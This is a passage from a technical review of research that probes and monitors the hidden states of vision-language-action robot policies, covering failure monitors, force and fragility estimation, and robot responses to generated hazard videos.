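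In a pilot, the researchers found no edit that worked at layers 9 and 13, which suggests that the network uses the instruction early. The late layers may still carry a readable copy of the instruction after it has stopped affecting the action. Researchers who choose a danger probe's layer by accuracy alone could likewise pick one where the representation of danger no longer affects what the policy does.

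Grant and colleagues also tested probes by deleting what they read. If $w$ holds a probe's weights, one can remove the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

$$x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With these directions deleted, the probe returns the same value for every input, so its R-squared for the robot's actions necessarily falls from 0.97–0.98 to about zero. The informative result is that the rollouts also failed, from which the researchers infer that the policy relies on them. That is plausible, but failure alone doesn't establish it, since deleting unrelated directions can also make a robot fail.

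### Why averaging ruined the motion but not the probes

Buurmeijer and colleagues obtained high probe scores from hidden states averaged over all tokens. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on averages over the action tokens and wrote the reconstruction back to each of those tokens. π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the reconstructions had an R-squared above 0.95. Autoencoders that handled each token separately kept the success rate at 81.3 percent.

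Suppose a chunk of 50 actions keeps the gripper open for the first 30 and closes it for the last 20. The hidden states at the 50 positions differ because the actions differ. An autoencoder can reproduce the average of these states almost perfectly, and the high R-squared measures only that. But giving all 50 positions the same vector removes the information about when to close the gripper.

Probing is easier because predicting whether the gripper closes at some point in the chunk takes only one number, which the average may still contain. A probe also doesn't change the hidden states, so it doesn't affect the robot's behavior. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers added only the autoencoder's edit to the original hidden states. The success rate was 73.3 percent, compared with zero when they overwrote the hidden states, so most of the damage came from the overwriting.

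Some models don't need the distinctions between tokens. X-VLA did better with averaged autoencoders than with separate ones (80.4 against 50.6 percent), and the choice made little difference for SmolVLA and GR00T. Jin and colleagues found that feature activity averaged over an entire OpenVLA rollout still predicted success, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on successes and on failures) of 0.79 to 0.93. But a danger probe that uses an average may show that the gripper will press on the glass without showing at which of the 50 actions, and that timing determines whether the robot can still stop.

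### Features tied to moments in a task

An autoencoder returns thousands of unlabeled features, and testing each one on a moving robot takes too long. Jin and colleagues use the robot's movements to decide which to test. An algorithm first approximates the gripper's path with straight lines, using the fewest points that keep the lines close to the path, usually four to seven per attempt. These points tend to fall where the arm changes what it is doing, such as when it grasps or releases an object. The researchers then group points from different attempts at a task by how similar they are in camera image, gripper state and progress, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of the attempts. Finally, they rank every feature by how sharply its activity spikes, jumps or drops within five steps of the remaining points.

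Switching off the top features in OpenVLA's last layer, one at a time, lowered success from 68.0 to 48.8 percent on average. Switching off the features with the highest average activity over the whole task lowered it only to 63.5 percent, and switching off random features made no difference, so the timing of a feature's activity helped identify the ones that matter. In π0.5's backbone, switching off any one of the top features lowered average success by no more than about 5 points, whichever ranking had picked it. In its action expert, switching off any one of them reduced average success to about 25 percent or less, and usually to nearly zero.

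Switching off an OpenVLA feature chosen for an event in one task lowered success in another task by about as much as in the original (17.3 points, against 17.8), so the effects were not specific to the event. Editing sparse features also did not lower success much more than editing ordinary directions. In one comparison in the action expert, weakening the top feature lowered success from 99 to 77 percent. An equally large edit along a principal component, one of the directions in which hidden states vary most, lowered it to 79.5 percent, and one along a random direction lowered it to 89 percent.

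Amplifying a feature produced more orderly changes. In two tasks with π0.5, the robot lifted the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher when one feature in each task was amplified by a factor of 1.5, and all 50 attempts succeeded. However, one of the two features came from the random sample, so finding it did not require the ranking. Amplifying another feature had also raised the bowl, but in a separate test it did not do so under an unrelated instruction.

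Because this method detects events from the gripper's path, it misses safety failures that don't change that path, such as a glass slipping or cracking. Jin and colleagues leave events defined by contact, force or object motion to future work.

### Naming the features behind a failure

Ahmed and colleagues use sparse features to detect that an attempt is going wrong and to describe why. They start with a fixed list of concepts, some about the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others about the coming action, such as "gripper closes next". They name a feature after a concept if the concept is true in at least 90 percent of the cases where the feature is active, and they keep the name only if this also holds in new episodes. Dozens of OpenVLA features passed this test, but none of its individual neurons did. The test limits false positives but allows many misses, since a feature can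 pass while staying inactive in up to 95 percent of the cases where its concept is true. A feature for "hand in the way" that missed this many cases would be a poor alarm on its own.

The monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switches on and off. A linear model combines these numbers into a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5 percent of successful training episodes would trigger a false alarm. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into one contribution per concept. In one OpenVLA failure, 30 percent of the evidence came from the decision to close the gripper, while no feature for a grasped bowl had ever become active. A language model turns such a record into a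 short note.

For π0.5, the researchers displaced and rotated objects in LIBERO so that about 30 percent of attempts failed. On 77 failures and 88 successes from new layouts, a monitor using the named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one using the complete hidden states. The named-feature monitor caught 99 percent of failures with 3 percent false alarms, while the hidden-state monitor caught 95 percent with 6 percent false alarms. The median alarm came 10 steps after the attempt had started to fail with named features, and 25 steps after with hidden states. The named-feature monitor for π0.5 is a decision-tree model, so the exact split into contributions doesn't apply to its results.

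The named concepts are the main gain here, because other detectors, such as SAFE, compress hidden states into a single failure score. The explanations are still unreliable. The note gave the correct failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record. On a physical arm, the standard version of the monitor scored AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, with uncertainty ranges that included chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so few frames showed the failure.

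### What an intervention has to show

A danger probe that only triggers a stop can work even if the policy doesn't use the information the probe reads. If hidden states differ reliably when a child's hand is in the way, the probe can detect the hand even if the policy represents it but doesn't avoid it. Researchers need causal evidence if they claim that the policy acts on the danger signal, or if they want to make the robot safer by editing that signal.

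Amplifying a feature that accurately predicts a movement can make that movement less frequent. In π0.5's action expert, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that predicted movement along the positive x-axis with high precision. When they fixed it at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 percent, while with random features it was 48 percent. Ordinary probes trained with labels had the same problem, so the autoencoder was not the cause. Suppressing an accurate "moving towards the hand" feature in such a model might therefore push the arm towards the hand. The controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues did move π0.5 in the intended direction, but its probes read the backbone, so the inversion may be limited to the action expert.

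The objection that strong edits push a network into unnatural states applies to the transplants of Grant and colleagues. By a distance measure that allows for the normal spread of hidden states, transplanted states at layer 16 were 46.9 from the centre, compared with 18.0 for natural ones. The researchers reply that random vectors were at least as far from the centre but redirected the robot no more often than chance. This is a fair answer for redirection, but the random vectors also lowered success on the robot's own task from 95 to 30 percent in one suite and from 92 percent to zero in another. A drop in success after an edit is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular meaning. A specific change that the researchers predicted, and that random edits of equal size don't produce, is much stronger evidence. For a danger feature, the arm would have to go round the hand and still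 deliver the glass, because a robot that freezes also avoids the hand.

The duration of an edit also matters. Jin and colleagues switched off one top feature per task in attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Success averaged 16.7 percent when the feature was off throughout, but 71.1 percent when it was off only for the last 30 steps. Long edits may let small errors add up until the robot reaches a state it has not encountered before.

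When a robot dataset is small, a feature may stand for a few memorised episodes instead of a general concept. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Aiden Swann and co-workers judged at most one in ten features to be general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low shares to averaging over tokens and naming features by hand, and their own feature names still applied on an OpenVLA task that the autoencoder had never seen. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes, and the transplant redirected the robot in all 54 attempts at each size. All three datasets came from the same ten tasks, so this is weak evidence about a policy with more varied training. Grant and colleagues expect transplants to have less effect on such a policy.

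## Contact, force and fragility

The experiments so far have mostly concerned where the gripper goes and what it picks up. A gripper that presses too hard can break a glass, but most VLAs neither receive force measurements nor output a force. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) tested whether hidden states contain information about force anyway. It probed 13 frozen models, some in several versions, including image encoders, video encoders, world models that generate video, and three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.7). None had force as an input or training target.

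### A probe for force

The researchers used two collections that pair video with force measurements. In Hoi!, a person opens drawers, doors and cabinets with a handheld gripper that measures the force it applies. RH20T contains recordings of robots doing more than 140 tasks under human remote control, with a force sensor at the wrist. The researchers cut both into windows of 8.5 seconds and divided each window into 32 time steps. The probe had to estimate the average force in each step, in newtons. (One newton is about the weight of 100 grams.)

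At each time step, the probe scores every image token with the same weights and keeps only the highest score:

$$\hat{u}_t = \max_k \left(w^\top z_{t,k} + b\right)$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is the hidden state of token $k$ at time step $t$. A fixed rescaling turns the score into newtons. If the forces in the training data have a mean of 2 N and a standard deviation of 4 N, a score of 1.5 becomes 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 8 N. Because the probe takes the maximum instead of the average, a single patch at the fingertips can determine the estimate. The probe is otherwise linear, so it can't do much computation of its own.

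Tristram and colleagues scored three of the probe's abilities separately. To test whether it detects *when* the gripper applies force, they counted every step with at least 2 N as contact and computed the AUROC. To test whether it tracks *how* the force changes, they computed the correlation $r$ between estimated and measured force within each contact, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. To test whether it recovers the *amount* of force, they computed R-squared over the contacts.

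A probe can do well on two of these and fail on the last. Say the force during a contact is 4, 12 and 8 N, and the probe estimates 3, 5 and 4 N. If it also estimates zero before and after, it detects the contact perfectly, and $r$ is 1 because the estimates rise and fall in proportion to the true values. But the squared errors add up to 1 + 49 + 16 = 66, while guessing the mean of 8 N every time would give 16 + 16 + 0 = 32. R-squared is therefore 1 − 66/32, or about −1.06. If the glass breaks at 10 N, the probe's estimates would not show that the force had passed that limit, since they never exceed 5 N.

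### Contact is readable, force mostly is not

The table shows a selection of the results on RH20T, which has almost 80 times as much test data as Hoi!.

| What the probe reads | When (AUROC) | How ($r$) | How much (R-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task name only, no video | 0.68 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| DINOv3 (single images) | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video encoder) | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DreamZero (world model for robots) | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
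| π0 | 0.74 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

π0 and GR00T detect contact well above chance, but the task name already accounts for much of that. For the first row, the researchers predicted the average force that the same task had produced in the training recordings, without looking at any video. This gives about three quarters of π0's margin over guessing. π0 also received the task description as its instruction, so part of its score may come from recognising the task. On Hoi!, with the camera on the gripper, contact was easier to detect. π0 scored 0.86 there and GR00T 0.85, but DINOv3, which processes each picture on its own and has nothing to do with robots, scored 0.90. Detecting contact may take little more than seeing a gripper up against an object.

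On RH20T, the two VLAs barely tracked force. Their estimates varied less than a fifth as much as the measured force, and they located the moment of greatest force to within a quarter of a second in only 24 and 25 percent of contacts, no better than chance. V-JEPA 2.1, which learned from video by predicting the features of missing parts, was the best frozen model on both datasets, explaining 17 percent of the variance in contact force on Hoi! and 13 percent on RH20T. Limits for contact with people are also in newtons, so a probe that detects only contact can't show whether a robot stays within them.

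The results are worst for light contacts. In the 45 percent of RH20T contacts that peaked below 5 N, no model's correlation exceeded 0.04. Above 20 N, V-JEPA reached 0.48 and π0 0.14. This matters for fragile objects, which can break at forces below the study's 2 N threshold for contact. In *VisForce*, Lee and Lim (2026) chose 0.12 N per finger as a grip that would let an egg slip from a robot hand, and 1 N per finger as one that would break it. The sensors differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a probe with a 2 N threshold could easily treat a crushing grip as no contact.

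Another problem is that the wrist sensor in RH20T barely registers grip force. When two fingers squeeze an egg from opposite sides, their forces largely cancel before they reach the wrist. A robot could crush an egg in mid-air while the sensor registered little more than the egg's weight. The RH20T results therefore concern pushing, pulling and lifting, and are not much evidence about grip force.

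Tristram and colleagues tested whether their simple probe caused the low scores. They rescaled its estimates to best fit the test data, which shows the most that any correction of scale could achieve. The probe then explained at most 14 percent of the variance on RH20T for any frozen model, with 5 percent for π0 and 4 percent for GR00T. Training the probe only on contact steps, or with a different error measure, didn't raise R-squared. A much larger probe with 4.3 million parameters improved the results somewhat for V-JEPA on Hoi!, but not for the other image and video encoders. They did not try the larger probe on the VLAs, so those may still encode force in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

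For π0 and GR00T, the researchers also read only the image tokens, before the action expert ran. If either model computes how firmly to press, it may well do so in the action expert. For OpenVLA, they included the hidden states of its seven action tokens, but it still had the lowest correlation of any model in Hoi!'s gripper view (0.15).

Asking a stronger general model to watch the video doesn't solve the problem. Four multimodal chat models estimated the peak force of each Hoi! contact from 16 video frames. GPT-6 Astra ranked the contacts best, with a correlation of 0.46, but its estimates were off by 11.2 N on average. Claude Fable 5.1 was off by only 5.7 N, but its estimates had almost no relation to which contacts were forceful. Always guessing the median peak from the training data would have been off by 6.7 N.

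### Robot training and force labels

The study compared four models trained on robot recordings with the base models they were developed from. In three of the four pairs, including GR00T and its base model Cosmos-Reason2, robot training made no measurable difference to force tracking. The exception was DreamZero, which had a correlation of 0.46 in Hoi!'s gripper view, compared with 0.35 for its base model. On RH20T, though, its correlation was slightly lower than the base model's (0.15 against 0.18). DreamZero also processes video in a different order from its base model, so the gain on Hoi! may not come from robot training.

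Tristram and colleagues suggest two reasons why the VLAs do so badly. First, a network can copy a demonstrated motion from what the camera shows, without estimating force. Second, the image encoders in VLAs learned to match pictures with text, which rewards recognising objects more than noticing subtle signs of contact. The scores at different depths support the second explanation. In π0 the correlation was only 0.15 at the encoder's output, improved little in the language model, and had fallen to −0.09 by the last layer.

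Training on force labels did help. The researchers added 15 million trainable parameters to V-JEPA 2.1 and trained it to predict the RH20T measurements. This gave a correlation of 0.33 and an R-squared of 0.23, compared with 0.19 and 0.10 for a probe on the same layer of the frozen model. They then applied the model and its probe to Hoi! without further training. The correlation in the gripper view was 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the frozen model. The timing of the force carried over to a different gripper, but its size did not, and R-squared was strongly negative, probably because the probe's scale in newtons came from another sensor on another robot. A danger threshold in newtons would need recalibrating for each robot.

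This experiment shows only that a network can learn something about force from video, because V-JEPA is not a robot policy. Other groups have built force into the policy itself. *TA-VLA* (2025) trains a VLA to predict the torque in the robot's joints together with its actions, which encourages the model to represent contact. *FAWAM* (2026) predicts future actions and the force at the gripper together, and compares the predicted force with the sensor reading during execution to detect contact that deviates from the plan. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs no force sensor once the robot is in use. Its gripper has soft fingers that bend under load, and a separate network estimates force from the bending. All three models output a predicted force or torque, which a monitor could read directly, without a trained probe.

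### Estimating force is not forecasting it

Tristram's probes estimate the force at a moment that the camera has already recorded. V-JEPA processes all 64 frames of a window together, so its estimate for one moment can draw on frames from several seconds later. π0 receives only the current image, but its probe still estimates the current force, not a future one. If the gripper is already pressing on the glass in that image, even a perfect estimate may come too late to prevent damage.

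A probe that forecasts force would need different labels. Researchers would save the model's hidden states when it computes each action chunk and pair them with the largest force the robot measures while executing that chunk. They would keep only chunks computed before the gripper touched anything. Otherwise the probe could score well by detecting contact that had already begun, since a gripper pressing on something now will probably still be pressing on it half a second later.

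The probe would also have to read the action expert or the finished chunk, because its forecast depends on the proposed action, and π0 can produce either a gentle or a rough chunk from the same image. For grip force, the sensors should be in the fingers and the test should include forces well below 2 N.

Such a probe would have to beat simple baselines. One is the task name, which detected contact surprisingly well. Another is the commanded motion, since the action chunk already specifies how fast the arm moves and how far the gripper will close. If a model given only the chunk and the distance to the object forecasts force equally well, the hidden states add nothing to the forecast. Researchers should also report errors on the highest forces separately, because in Hoi! even the best probes were off by about 6 N on average for the top tenth of forces.

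*ForceWAM* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can forecast contact force after training on force. Its world model predicts future images and contact forces. When a real robot flipped a box, the predicted and measured forces both built up as the tool engaged the box, stayed high during the rotation and fell as the tool separated. However, their peak values did not match, and the peak is the most important part of the forecast for a fragile object. The comparison also covers only one attempt.

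### Recognising a fragile object

A model can represent a glass as fragile and still fully close the gripper on it. Recognising that the glass is fragile and planning a gentle grip therefore need separate tests.

There is a direct test of recognition. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, probed seven VLAs, including π0, π0.5, OpenVLA and GR00T N1.7, for fragility and eleven other properties. The fragility labels came from GPT-4.1, which answered for every pair of objects which one was more fragile. Its answers agreed with human judgements 81 percent of the time. The probe received the difference between the hidden states for two objects and had to predict the more fragile one:

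$$h = w^\top (x_i - x_j) + b$$

If $h$ is positive, the probe ranks object $i$ as more fragile. Xu took the hidden states from a single frame early in each recording, with an instruction such as "pick up the egg", and tested the probe on objects held out of training.

The result was positive but weak. The probe ranked about 69 percent of pairs correctly from the tokens of the object's name, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only two of the twelve properties, one of them mass, had a smaller margin over guessing. The object's material, category and even price were easier to read. Robot training seems to have weakened the signal in the name tokens, where accuracy for fragility was 10 percentage points lower in the VLAs than in the vision-language models they came from. This was one of the largest drops for any property. Fragility accuracy in the image tokens was 3 points higher in the VLAs.

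These scores may also overstate what the models represent. GPT-4.1 assigned the fragility labels from the objects' names, so a raw egg and a wooden toy egg would get the same label. The probe may only recognise kinds of object that tend to break, or it may detect glass and ceramic, since scores for material were nearly twice as far above chance. Xu found no sign that fragility shapes the hidden states of the images or actions more broadly, because objects of similar fragility were no closer together in them than other objects.

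Xu tested whether the models act on a physical property only for mass. In the LIBERO simulator, Xu raised the weight of a milk carton from 32 to 309 grams and changed the instruction to "full carton of milk", with similar changes to other containers. Mugs and bowls instead had visible coffee or soup in them. Xu then compared the first ten commands after the grasp using a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average difference between original and heavier object}}{\text{average difference between repeats with the same object}}$$

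A ratio of 1 means that the heavier object changed the commands no more than an ordinary repeat did. When the instruction named a full container, five of six models scored between 0.99 and 1.05 for vertical motion. Two of these five, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, reacted to visible contents, but they lifted the heavier object faster, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly. SmolVLA scored 1.38 and lifted more slowly. But it did almost the same when the instruction named an *empty* carton and the weight had not changed, so it was probably reacting to the new wording.

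Xu's study has no equivalent test for fragility. One could put a real glass and then a visually distinct plastic copy in the same place, and compare how far and how fast the model closes the gripper.

### Whether the model has a gentle grip to plan

Most grippers receive a target opening instead of a force. If an object stops the fingers before they reach the target, the motor keeps pushing, and it pushes harder the further away the target is. For example, a gripper that presses with 0.5 N for every millimetre of remaining distance would grip a 45-millimetre-wide egg with 1 N if the target were 43 millimetres, and with 22.5 N if the target were zero. A VLA can therefore grip gently without outputting a force, by choosing a suitable target.

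VLAs rarely move delicate objects without gripping them too hard. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on moving eggs, cherry tomatoes, paper cups and other objects in two simulators. After each attempt, it used published material data to calculate a damage threshold, the force the object could have withstood at the points where the gripper held it, and compared this with the simulated force. In SimplerEnv, ten models moved the more delicate objects successfully in 48.3 percent of attempts, but did so without exceeding the damage threshold in only 13.5 percent. For the egg, the figures were 45.0 and 0.8 percent.

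The researchers have not yet checked these damage estimates on real objects, and the forces depend on how stiffly the simulated gripper holds its target. The gripper commands, which don't depend on the damage estimates or the stiffness, clustered near fully open and fully closed, with similar patterns for eggs, cherry tomatoes and walnuts. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which developers often reduce the gripper's position to "open" or "closed". Even if the demonstrator held an egg carefully, such a label shows only that the gripper closed.

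This limits what a probe can find. If a model sends much the same closing command for an egg and a walnut, its hidden states may well distinguish the two objects, but they contain no plan for a gentler grip. A monitor could still raise an alarm when the hidden states indicate a fragile object and the action chunk closes the gripper completely. This would catch many bad grips even if the model doesn't represent force, although fragility readings as weak as Xu's would cause many misses and false alarms.

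Park and colleagues also retrained one model, QwenGR00T, with closing targets suited to each object. Its rate of damage-free success rose from 13.9 to 25.0 percent, but its overall success rate fell from 70.8 to 38.9 percent. It learned to move boiled potatoes without damage, which the original never did. It still closed almost fully on a slippery ice cube, so it had not just learned to grip everything more weakly. But it never moved an egg undamaged, and it still crushed paper cups, perhaps because the new labels were the same for all cups. The retrained model was also trained on less varied data than the original, which may account for part of the drop in overall success.

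### Putting force into the action

*Tactile-VLA* is the clearest behavioural evidence that a VLA can adapt its grip to an object. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, started from π0, added touch sensors in the gripper and extended the action expert so that it outputs a target force as well as a target position. A controller compares the target force with the measured force. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it shifts the commanded position in proportion:

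$$P = P_{\text{target}} + K\,(F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{measured}})$$

If the gripper presses with 3 N when the target is 1 N, the difference is −2 N and the fingers open slightly. The human demonstrators used a handheld gripper with the same kind of touch sensors, so the training data includes how hard they pressed.

The researchers then had the robot lift twelve objects, ten times each, and counted a grasp as successful only if the object showed no visible deformation. With four heavy objects, such as an iron cube and a nail, π0 succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts and Tactile-VLA in 95 percent. With four fragile objects, π0 succeeded in 12.5 percent and Tactile-VLA in 90 percent. π0 failed every time with a blueberry and a paper box, neither of which was in the training data, while Tactile-VLA succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. Tactile-VLA also pressed harder on heavy objects than on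 fragile ones.

The model also learned to connect words with force. In a task with a USB plug, it applied 0.51 N when told "softly" and 2.57 N when told "hard", while π0 used about the same force for both. With a charger, which had not been paired with these words in training, the model applied 4.68 N for "softly" and 9.13 N for "hard", while π0 pushed slightly harder for "softly" than for "hard".

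Huang and colleagues conclude that the underlying vision-language model already contained knowledge of physical interaction and that touch made it usable. The blueberry result fits that explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of Tactile-VLA's sensors, outputs and training data, all of which differ from π0's. The training objects also included two soft fruits, so the model may have treated the blueberry like one of them. Nobody probed its hidden states to check. This uncertainty matters less for a monitor, because the target force is part of the model's output and can be read before contact.

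A version of the model that reasons in writing gives another kind of advance warning. When it failed to wipe chalk off a blackboard with 3.5 N, it wrote that it needed more force and tried again with 6.7 N. This version succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 15 percent without written reasoning. Pressing harder after a failure is sensible for chalk but dangerous if the robot is pushing against a stuck glass. A monitor could read such a note before the next attempt begins.

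In other systems, people judge how fragile an object is. In Lee and Lim's experiment, a model based on π0.5 controlled a robot hand and received the desired force for each finger as arrows drawn into a picture of the goal. The hand successfully lifted an egg in 70 percent of attempts and a toothpaste tube in 80 percent. The model learned to apply a given force, but this is not evidence that it represents eggs as fragile.

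### Properties that the camera cannot show

Camera images lack some of the information needed for a safe grip. Van der Merwe, Shehab and colleagues (2026), in *TAP-VLA*, had a robot sort opaque medicine bottles that weighed 38 grams empty and 422 grams full. Using only cameras, π0.5 sorted them no better than chance. It sorted 24 of 30 correctly when readings from touch sensors were drawn into its camera images as small lines. Full and empty bottles look the same, so no probe of a camera-only model can detect the difference before the robot lifts the bottle.

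Such properties become readable once the robot has handled the object. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) trains a small non-linear probe to estimate a bar's centre of mass from the internal state of a policy that has already tried to pick up or push the bar and adapted to the outcome. A danger probe could work similarly during the first light touch, before the fingers squeeze the object.

The gripper's own motor can indicate contact. If it draws more current while the fingers slow down, they have probably met something hard. In *MIM-VLA*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise contact and squeezing from the motor's current, position and speed, and used its output to control a VLA's grip. In a test of the gripper alone, without camera input, the system picked up, held and released a raw egg intact in only 6 of 20 attempts, but a version without the motor history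 managed 1 of 20. The system had not been trained on eggs. With cherry tomatoes and biscuits, which were in its training data, it succeeded in 50 and 15 percent of attempts.

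## People and visible hazards

A camera can usually show a hand in the gripper's way, but not the weight of an opaque bottle. If a VLA represents the hand as a danger, its hidden states should change, and ideally so should its motion. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) looked for both changes in three VLAs, using videos of household robots causing accidents.

### Artificial accidents

Researchers can't film robots injuring people, so Vo and Phung used AI-generated videos. They took 1,200 five-second clips from the dataset introduced in *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its six categories are hands, whole people, fire, electricity, water and falling objects. Yin and colleagues started from real robot recordings in DROID. For the hand category, an image model replaced the object the robot was about to pick up with a knife or another cutting tool. If nobody was in the picture,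 the model also added an open human hand where the robot was going to set the object down. A video model then animated the edited picture.

Another 306 clips came from *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether vision-language models can spot a robot's unsafe actions in time. Pu and colleagues marked when the robot visibly starts towards the accident, when the accident becomes unavoidable and when the impact happens. A warning earns full credit only if it comes at least 200 milliseconds before the accident becomes unavoidable.

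Vo and Phung showed the clips to VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, using two versions of each model that developers had fine-tuned for different simulators. The models received one frame at a time, about 12 per second of video, with no earlier frames or real joint readings. The researchers kept the instruction ("complete the household task") and the starting noise fixed, so only the picture could change a model's response.

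### Transition surprise

For the internal reaction, Vo and Phung measured how unusual the change in a hidden state is from one frame to the next. They call this transition surprise. Let $H_t$ be the hidden state for the frame at time $t$, and $H_{t_-}$ the one for the frame before. The rate of change is

$$\delta_t = \frac{H_t - H_{t_-}}{t - t_-}$$

They then compared this rate with the rates in calm frames, which come from early in the clips, before any harm is visible:

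$$Q_t = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(\delta_{t,j} - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \varepsilon\,\overline{\sigma^2}}}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $j$-th number's rate of change in calm frames. The tiny term with $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a hidden state of two numbers goes from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.3, 2.8) in a tenth of a second, a rate of (3, 8) per second. If the calm rates have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, these rates are 3 and 4 standard deviations above the mean, and $Q$ is √(9 + 16) = 5. If both rates were one standard deviation above the mean, $Q$ would be about 1.4.

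In all six model versions and both datasets, surprise in the image encoder and the language layers rose as the accident approached and peaked when the harm became visible. The layers that generate actions reacted less.

Much of the rise occurs because generated videos drift away from their first frame, and the calm frames all come from the first seconds. When Vo and Phung compared only frames from the same second of a clip, the rise before impact disappeared in HomeSafe-Bench and only the peak at impact remained. Under the benchmark's scoring, a signal at impact is too late to be a useful warning. In RoboShackles, the earlier rise remained after this control, but the motion of objects on screen rose in the same way. When Vo and Phung then compared frames with similar object motion and similar changes in appearance, such as spills or flashes, the difference in the vision and language layers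 shrank to about a third.

GR00T N1.7 is the most interesting exception. After the harm became visible, its language layers remained significantly unusual even compared with frames matched for time, visual change and type of danger, so movement on screen can't explain the result. The harm itself could, but flames and injuries are also rare in robot recordings, and something rare but harmless, such as a burst of confetti, might have the same effect. Editing artefacts are another possible cause. Yin and colleagues discarded clips with severe faults, such as floating arms or objects that appear from nowhere, but milder faults could still make the layers respond unusually.

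The score also can't detect a hazard that stays still. If a child's hand rests on the shelf throughout a clip, the hand adds nothing to the change between frames. In the RoboShackles hand clips, the knife and the hand are already in the first frame, so the calm frames contain the hazard too. Transition surprise therefore measures a reaction to the accident, but a monitor would need to detect the hazard beforehand.

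### Where the first action goes

The second test asked whether a model's first predicted action takes the gripper closer to the danger. The videos contain no 3D measurements, so Vo and Phung estimated depth from the pictures and rebuilt the distance between gripper and danger in a simple simulated scene. If the gripper starts at distance $d_0$ from the danger, ends at distance $d_1$ and is displaced by a length $s$, the score is

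$$R = \frac{d_0 - d_1}{s}$$

A gripper that travels 4 centimetres and gets 3 centimetres closer to a hand scores 0.75. Scores above 0.5 count as moving straight at the danger, scores below −0.5 as moving away, and scores in between as moving sideways. If the gripper made short movements in random directions, a quarter would count as straight at the danger, a quarter as away and half as sideways.

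In RoboShackles, all three models mostly moved towards the danger. GR00T and VLA-JEPA also did so in HomeSafe-Bench, while X-VLA moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often. Vo and Phung conclude that a model may still carry out the task by default even when it represents danger internally.

That reading is plausible, but the test lacks the most important comparison, which is with calm frames. The researchers scored only the frame in which the harm appears and the last frame of the clip. If a model moves towards the same spot just as often before the accident, the danger has no effect. If it moved there 90 percent of the time before and 70 percent after, the danger would have made it more careful, even though most of its actions still went the wrong way. The spot also tends to be where the robot had work to do. In many of the hand clips, the hand lies exactly where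 the original robot was going to put something down, so a model that heads for the obvious place to work will head for the hand.

The result also covers people less well than objects. Vo and Phung kept only scenes in which they could locate the gripper and preserve the estimated distance, which left 815 of 2,157 frames from RoboShackles and 166 of 399 from HomeSafe-Bench. This filter removed most frames in the category that shows whole people.

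Yin and colleagues had run a cruder behavioural test on the same clips, counting a response as safe only if the model commanded almost no motion. Most of the 13 models failed on every clip, and the best, OpenVLA, failed on 95.67 percent. But a robot that carefully steered round the hand would fail too. The test also had no harmless scenes for comparison, so the figures may just mean that VLAs nearly always move.

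Yin and colleagues then trained one model, WoG, to stay still in hazardous clips. Its failure rate fell from 98.92 to 9.67 percent, and to 0.5 percent for hands. However, all the hazardous training examples were generated, while all the safe ones were real recordings, so WoG may have learned to stop when a picture looks edited or when the instruction sounds harmful. Testing it on harmless pictures from the same image editor would be a simple check for the first possibility. The training also reduced success on one set of ordinary simulated tasks from 73.7 to 64.1 percent.

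### When ignoring people counts as robustness

Ignoring people can look like a strength or a fault in a robot, depending on where the people are. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, Su, Meo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT and π0 to control a light, flexible arm, and also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a rigid UR5. They let people move freely in view of the camera while the robots worked. The researchers report that the people had "zero influence" as long as they did not cover or interrupt the workspace, and describe this as strong robustness to human presence. They do not report the number of trials.

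A robot that stops whenever somebody walks past is useless for putting the orange on the plate, so it helps if the policy performs equally well whatever people do. But such a policy may also fail to slow down when someone comes close, for example to reach for the plate. The check excluded people in the workspace, so it can't show whether the policy would slow down.

In another of the team's tests, people stopped the flexible arm or pushed it away for about five seconds, and it then returned to its path and finished the task. This result has the same ambiguity. Returning is useful if the push was an accident, but somebody who pushes a robot away may well want it to stay away. It is fairly harmless in the flexible arm, which weighs only 5 kilograms and bends on contact, but would be more dangerous in a rigid arm.

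Unchanged performance also does not show whether the models represented the person. The image encoder may have discarded the person as background. The hidden states may have contained the person's position without the action layers using it, as Grant and colleagues found for some instructions. Or the model may have detected the person and correctly continued because the person was not in the way. Su and colleagues recorded task performance, which would be the same in all three cases, and did not examine the hidden states.

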